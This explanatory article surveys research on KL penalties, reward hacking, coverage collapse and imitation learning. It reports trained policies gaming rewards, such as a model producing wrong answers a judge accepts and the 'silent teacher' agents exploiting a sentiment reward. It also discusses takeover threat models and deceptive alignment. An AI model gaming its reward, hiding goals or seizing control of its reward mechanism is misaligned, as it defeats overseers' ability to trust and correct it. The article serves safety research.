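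Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. The guarantee for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of the intended reward, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. They conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

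The last column of the table shows why researchers have proposed chi-squared penalties. Chi-squared divergence (the new policy's average density ratio, minus 1) grows as the policy concentrates on rarer errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise an average by more than

σ × √(chi-squared divergence),

where σ is the standard deviation under the base policy. In the example σ is 0.87, so a chi-squared budget of 1 limits the extra overrating to 0.87 points. The best policy under such a penalty has a density ratio that rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) builds a direct alignment method on this divergence. The bound does require a finite standard deviation, which the most extreme heavy-tailed distributions lack.

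Changing the reward can have a similar effect. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) replace each score with its quantile, the share of base responses that score no higher. Their aim was to make Z easy to calculate. With normally distributed scores and a λ of 0.1, they found that estimating it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With quantiles, it is simply

λ(exp(1/λ) − 1).

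Since no quantile exceeds 1, the optimal policy's density ratio is at most exp(1/λ)/Z, which is almost exactly 1/λ when λ is small. At λ = 0.1 the cap is 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and a response overrated by a million points gets no more weight than if it were overrated by one. A trained network only approximates the optimal policy, so it may exceed the cap. On a set of programming problems, the method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for the best-known direct alignment method.

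### Recipes without a KL penalty

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most systems trained on human feedback still used a KL penalty as of 2026. Practice differs for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the recipes for the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of training without the penalty. The penalty slows training, and a rule that checks the final answer leaves less room for error than a learned reward model. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge.

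Their alternative steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the network's parameters change slightly. The idea is that an exploit is often a narrow peak in the proxy reward. A judge might accept a wrong answer only if it is formatted in a particular way. Training penalises the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes. In one run on school mathematics problems, a small model learned to produce wrong answers that a language-model judge accepted, and its gradient grew sharply just as its true accuracy collapsed. The penalty prevented this, and across several experiments it worked better than a KL penalty.

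The supporting theory assumes that the true reward varies smoothly and that actions are continuous, whereas words are discrete. It also gives no protection when the proxy consistently overrates a broad region of behaviour. The method also does not cap how likely any response can become.

A reward model trained to give low estimates for unfamiliar responses can also substitute for a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty helped considerably with an ordinary reward model, but that the policy did better without it when the reward model was pessimistic.

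### Coverage collapse and moving references

Reinforcement learning can also make the best responses rarer while the average reward rises. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, which changes each response's score inside the model in proportion to

its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

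Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, a decent one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 75%, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 20%. After one training step of size 1, the probability of the decent response rises to 79% and that of the best one falls to 4.7%. The decent response gains on the best one only because it was more common to begin with. The average reward still improves, from 0.725 to 0.760.

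Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the best response becomes exponentially rare before training recovers, even though the base policy produced it often. This can happen with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the best response from becoming rare during training. The proof uses a constructed problem without a neural network, but they expect the effect to persist in real training.

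Their remedy is to reset the reference policy regularly, so that the penalty applies to the distance from a recent policy instead of the base policy. Each round can then use a strong penalty, and the policy still reaches the optimum over many rounds. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets also improved summaries from models trained on human feedback. They attribute the improvement to the policy reaching flatter regions of the reward, where the reward is more accurate.

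However, resets remove the limit on total distance from human behaviour. With normally distributed rewards, ten optimal rounds of 1 nat each raise the average reward by 14 standard deviations and end 100 nats from the base policy. The robot-training method RECAP instead restarts every round from the original model to avoid drift.

### New abilities or likelier ones

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether training on checkable answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use the ones it already has. The usual measure is pass-at-k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

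Those who think that training only sharpens existing abilities look for tests on which the trained model solves more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base model solves more when given many. Suppose the base model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 2% chance of solving each problem in the other half. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%.

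| Model | Pass-at-1 | Pass-at-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 45% | 51% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, yet it can solve fewer problems overall. Coverage collapse would produce this pattern. The way REINFORCE learns also supports the argument. Huang and colleagues point out that if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else 0, REINFORCE learns nothing from a batch without a correct answer. It therefore has nothing to reinforce on a problem that the base model practically never solves.

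The case for new abilities rests on problems that the trained model solves but the base model fails at every attempt, even at large k. The mechanism above does not rule this out, because a network shares its parameters across problems. Learning from easier problems may raise its success rate on harder ones from almost zero to a level where they also begin to supply rewards. Huang and colleagues' theory suggests that the training method also matters, because resetting the reference preserves the rare good answers that ordinary training can lose.

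Pass-at-k can overstate or understate what a base model can do. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing solves 63% of problems within 1,000 attempts, so a base model's success at large k may be luck. Pass-at-k also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. A failure in 256 attempts does not show that an answer was impossible, because, as Wahi explains, a language model normally gives every allowed text some probability, even texts that no realistic number of samples would produce.

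The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two, the base model could already produce the solution, but a user would have needed about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. The divergence from the base model is only 6.2 nats, with a density ratio of 500,000. Whether or not the ability counts as new, testers who sampled the base model a few thousand times would probably never have seen the behaviour, and so could not have checked it for harm.

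## When the limit is set against a model of the demonstrator

A KL penalty on a language model limits its distance from the base policy, which is a network trained to imitate people. Designers would rather limit its distance from the people themselves, but they can't measure that distance because nobody knows how likely a person was to write a given response. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy can stay close to an imitator and still do things that the people would never do.

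### Why closeness does not carry over

Suppose an office worker never deletes a customer's files. A model trained to imitate the worker deletes them one time in a thousand, and a new policy copies the model exactly. The new policy's KL divergence from the imitator is zero. The worker's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. But the new policy's divergence from the worker includes the term

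0.001 × ln(0.001/0),

which is infinite.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that guarantees that two towns each within 10 km of a third are within 20 km of each other. Imitation training reduces the worker's KL divergence from the imitator. This divergence is an average over the things the worker does, so it barely increases when the imitator gives a small probability to something the worker never does.

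The same problem arises if the worker deletes the files once in a billion times instead of never. A policy within one nat of the imitator can still delete them 22% of the time. A quantilizer's guarantee also assumes the demonstrator's true probabilities. If its ratio cap of 10 is measured from the imitator instead, it could delete the files 1% of the time, which is ten million times as often as the worker.

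### How an ideal imitator predicts

A better imitator would give the deletion a lower probability. Cohen and colleagues therefore examine an ideal imitator, which predicts by Bayesian reasoning.

A Bayesian imitator considers many candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. After every recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose one model of a driver gives braking a probability of 90%, another gives it 30%, and both start with a weight of one half. If the driver brakes, the weights become 75% and 25%. The imitator's own prediction, called a Bayesian mixture, is the weighted average

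ξ(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h) ν(a|h),

where h is the history so far, ν is a candidate model and w is its weight. In the example, the predicted probability of braking rises from 60% to 75%.

In Solomonoff induction, the candidates are all the programs that could generate predictions, and a program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L). A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. K(x) denotes the length of the shortest program that describes x.

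### Little constraint after a new event

The main theorem concerns what happens after an event E that has never occurred before, such as the first day of a new decade. Let v be any expected reward below the highest possible one. The theorem states that some policy π earns more than v after E and has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d.

(The printed theorem divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a limit about twice as large. The proof supports the smaller one.)

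K(U) is the length of a program that computes the total reward, and it is small if the program just adds up reward signals. K(E) is small if the event is easy to describe. The constant d covers the code that searches through possible policies.

The remaining term describes the target reward v multiplied by the imitator's probability for the whole history. This product determines when the search stops. We can choose v so that the product is a round number. If the history has a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000), describing a product within 1% of the exact one takes about 20 bits for the exponent and 7 for the leading digits, plus a few to mark where each number ends.

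The proof gives every candidate model ν a twin. The twin behaves exactly like ν until E happens and then switches to π. Its program is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν. The two make the same predictions until E, so no record from before E can change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and for every possible series of later actions y,

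ξ(y) ≥ 2^(−Δ) π(y).

The density ratio π(y)/ξ(y) is therefore never above 2^Δ, so the KL divergence is at most Δ ln 2.

The demonstrator's behaviour does not appear in Δ. Even if a trader has been honest every day for 40 years, the records are equally consistent with "always honest" and "honest until the new decade, then profit-maximising". The imitator gives more weight to the shorter description but does not rule out the longer one.

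If Δ were 20, the imitator might make the switch on its own only once in a million times, while a policy with a budget of 13.9 nats could make it every time. With one nat, a policy could still switch at least 9.5% of the time. A real program would need more than 20 bits. If Δ were 1,000, switching would require up to 693 nats, but the limit in the theorem applies to the agent's whole life. An average allowance of 0.01 nats per decision would add up to that much after about 69,000 decisions. Because KL divergences add up over time, the agent can imitate the base policy until E happens without using any of its budget, then use all of it afterwards.

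An optimiser that finds the best policy within such a budget will earn at least as much as π. This is harmless if the reward is right. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with an agent that could get the highest possible reward by taking control of the mechanism that issues it and preventing people from interfering.

### Why more data helps slowly

More records from the demonstrator can weaken the theorem's conclusion only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest event yet to occur is more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

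The proof relies on time steps whose numbers have short descriptions. Most numbers near a billion take about 30 bits to write down, but a few, such as 10^9, can be described in far fewer. After a billion steps, step 10^10 is still in the future, and it is hardly more complicated to describe than step 10^9 was. There is always a later step whose number has an unusually short description for its size.

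However, these dates are also increasingly far apart, and an agent that stops after two billion steps will never reach step 10^10. For an agent that runs for a limited time, the danger depends more on how often simple but unfamiliar things happen. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance would not necessarily help. Total variation distance is the total probability that a new policy moves from some actions to others. A limit of 5% lets the policy move almost 5% of its probability to any action, including one the demonstrator never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising policy under this limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A KL limit measured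 from a perfect copy would at least rule out any action the demonstrator never takes.

### The silent teacher

To look for a similar effect in a real network, the team used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, which had been trained only to predict text. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and another was the base policy for an agent that played the teacher. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

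A fixed KL penalty per token did not work well. A low penalty stopped affecting training once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and with a high penalty the agent never learned anything. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation and that chose how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

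The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silence can earn more total reward because it leaves room for more replies. For example, if a spoken exchange takes 40 tokens and earns the maximum of 1, six fit in 240 tokens and earn 6 points. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens, 30 fit in the same space and earn 15 points. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for even more replies.

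The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model itself predicted that the silence would continue, so maintaining it used little more. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agent used nearly all of it trying to establish the pattern and had moderate success.

GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the first-named teacher.

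| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same. This halved the divergence per token, yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The researchers advise developers to consider the total divergence, because a low average per token can hide one large change at the start.

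The experiment supports part of the theory, since adopting a simple behaviour required only a small departure from the imitator and continuing it added little more. But silence is a simple behaviour in itself, whereas the policy in the theorem is simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify this step. The conversation also contained no event comparable to E.

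It is also uncertain how far the agents were from real teachers. A policy that is always silent is more than 10 nats from real teachers if they are silent in fewer than about one in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers think it implausible that teachers are silent even that often. But the 10-nat agents were not always silent. If they were silent in half of their conversations, the rate for real teachers would have to be below about one in two billion for the agents to be 10 nats away. Nobody measured that rate. An experiment in which the demonstrator is itself a program could measure exactly how far an agent is from both the demonstrator and the model of it.

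### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL divergence from a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator ranks the candidate models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these top models assigns. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator requests an action from the demonstrator.

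| | Brake | Coast | Accelerate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Model B | 70% | 25% | 5% | |
| Model C | 85% | 10% | 5% | |
| Cautious imitator | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

An equally weighted mixture of the driver models would accelerate 3.3% of the time. The cautious imitator never does, because at least one plausible model of the driver never accelerates.

If the top models include the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, because the policy's probabilities are divided by smaller numbers. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. A cap on the density ratio relative to the imitator would also hold relative to the demonstrator, for the same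 reason.

The true model of the demonstrator stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, the probability is at least 99%. After a new event, the twin models that switch to another policy predict different actions from the ordinary models, so the imitator asks the demonstrator instead of acting.

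The three researchers also prove that the questions become rare. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With three actions and the same w and α, this comes to about 7 × 10³¹. The bound is finite, so asking must eventually fade, but it would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any real system will run.

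In a small simulation, the imitator queried the demonstrator far less often than that. The demonstrator is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature to be present with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and leaves if the recommendations clearly don't fit. This gives about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run, or roughly one for every 25 recommendations, and no client left. After 1,000 steps of one run, the top models gave one combination of features probabilities between 11% and 44%. The imitator used the lowest of these, 11%, while the agent's true probability was 22%.

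The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates, and designers must set α without knowing w. Nobody has a practical way to compute the cautious imitator for anything as complex as human language. Taking the lowest probability from several separately trained networks might approximate it, but that probability is still too high if they all make the same mistake. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this shortcut without a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

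Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, the method would only limit the policy's KL divergence from the person, which can still let a one-in-a-million disaster become common.

### Do real networks resemble the ideal imitator?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a trained network does not keep a list of weighted programs. The network may give a twin far less than 2^(−Δ) of the probability, and then the theorem's bound does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry developers whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. They also cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

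The failure of the triangle inequality does not depend on any of this. It affects any imitator that gives some probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, and a language model normally gives some probability to every possible text. How much probability a network gives to a simple change of behaviour after a new event is an empirical question, and the silent teacher is only one example.

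### Room for superhuman work

Another objection is that a policy that must stay close to normal human behaviour cannot do anything people can't. We can recognise a cure for malaria even if we could not have thought of the steps that led to it, so a reward for the result may still be meaningful in situations where a model of human behaviour gives no guidance. A defender of the limit could reply that if we can use past rewards to score a new situation, we may also be able to use past behaviour to infer what would be normal in it.

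How much improvement a KL budget allows depends on the kind of improvement. If one demonstrator in 22,000 is brilliant, 10 nats are enough for the policy to act like that person all the time. But if no demonstrator is consistently better than the others, and the task requires 10,000 separate decisions that people get right half the time, 10 nats spread evenly over them raise the success rate on each decision to only about 52%.

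Cohen and colleagues accept that the limit could hold back superhuman intelligence, and claim only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Cohen and Hutter's earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), studies a related agent that maximises reward under pessimistic assumptions and consults a human mentor. It proves that the agent's performance at least approaches the mentor's and gives a toy case in which the agent does better. It argues only informally that the agent should modestly exceed a human mentor on complex tasks.

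### Is imitation safe without a reward?

The twins in the theorem are dangerous because an optimiser searches for them. An imitator that makes the switch by itself once in a million times is a much smaller risk. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced system would be unlikely to cause human extinction if it were trained only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. Training pushes the system towards good imitation, and a system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation.

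Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, several of which suppose that a goal-seeking process inside the imitator takes over. David Krueger's forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that an imitator of human decisions should learn an approximation of the planning behind them. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the imitator then adopts perfect planning because "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler description than "achieve it as a person would". They reply that human planning is visibly imperfect, so the data would count against that description. A model that plans perfectly only in certain situations could fit the data but would be needlessly complicated.

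Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter answer that the planner only returns a plan to the rest of the program. If it works out which emails would get computers built, nothing happens until something sends them. Yudkowsky also suggested that the part of a predictor that decides what to think about might seize resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest model of its situation does not include such effects.

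The safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a predictor that gives serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will later insert harmful errors. Cohen and Hutter think it simpler to suppose that the data come from the same range of worlds without the beings. The writer Gwern Branwen describes an imitator that acts as if it were in a story about an AI taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe such a takeover but cannot write a plan that would work.

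The last argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a hidden agent imitates people during training to protect its parameters and pursues its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would form beliefs about a world that continues after the next training update. They also argue that if the agent's only useful job is to approve the output of an honest imitator, training should replace it with something that always approves. They admit that the question remains open, since the answer may depend on the network's design.

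The basic argument for this limit relies on good imitation in situations with few or no human examples. No one has had the option of controlling all of humanity, so records give little evidence of what people would do with it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper published by LawZero, warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. An imitator limited to human abilities would be less worrying in this respect, but also less useful.

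*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on LessWrong, argues that imitation cannot reproduce the way people keep learning. Suppose a network studies every stage of a chess program's progress from beginner to grandmaster. To extend that progress far beyond grandmaster level without further training, the network would have to do the equivalent of learning from millions of games while its parameters stay fixed. People who spend months on a new scientific problem also learn things they did not know at the start. In the post's view, the right model of such learning is far outside what these networks can represent. If engineers add code that keeps updating the network, the post attributes the learning to that code and not to imitation.

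Defenders of imitation think that better methods, trained on longer records, could in principle copy how people learn as well as what they have learned, but this is unsettled. If the added learning method maximises a reward instead of copying human learning, Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies to the system. For example, an agent that first imitates Pac-Man players who spare the ghosts, and then trains on the score, will soon stop sparing them.
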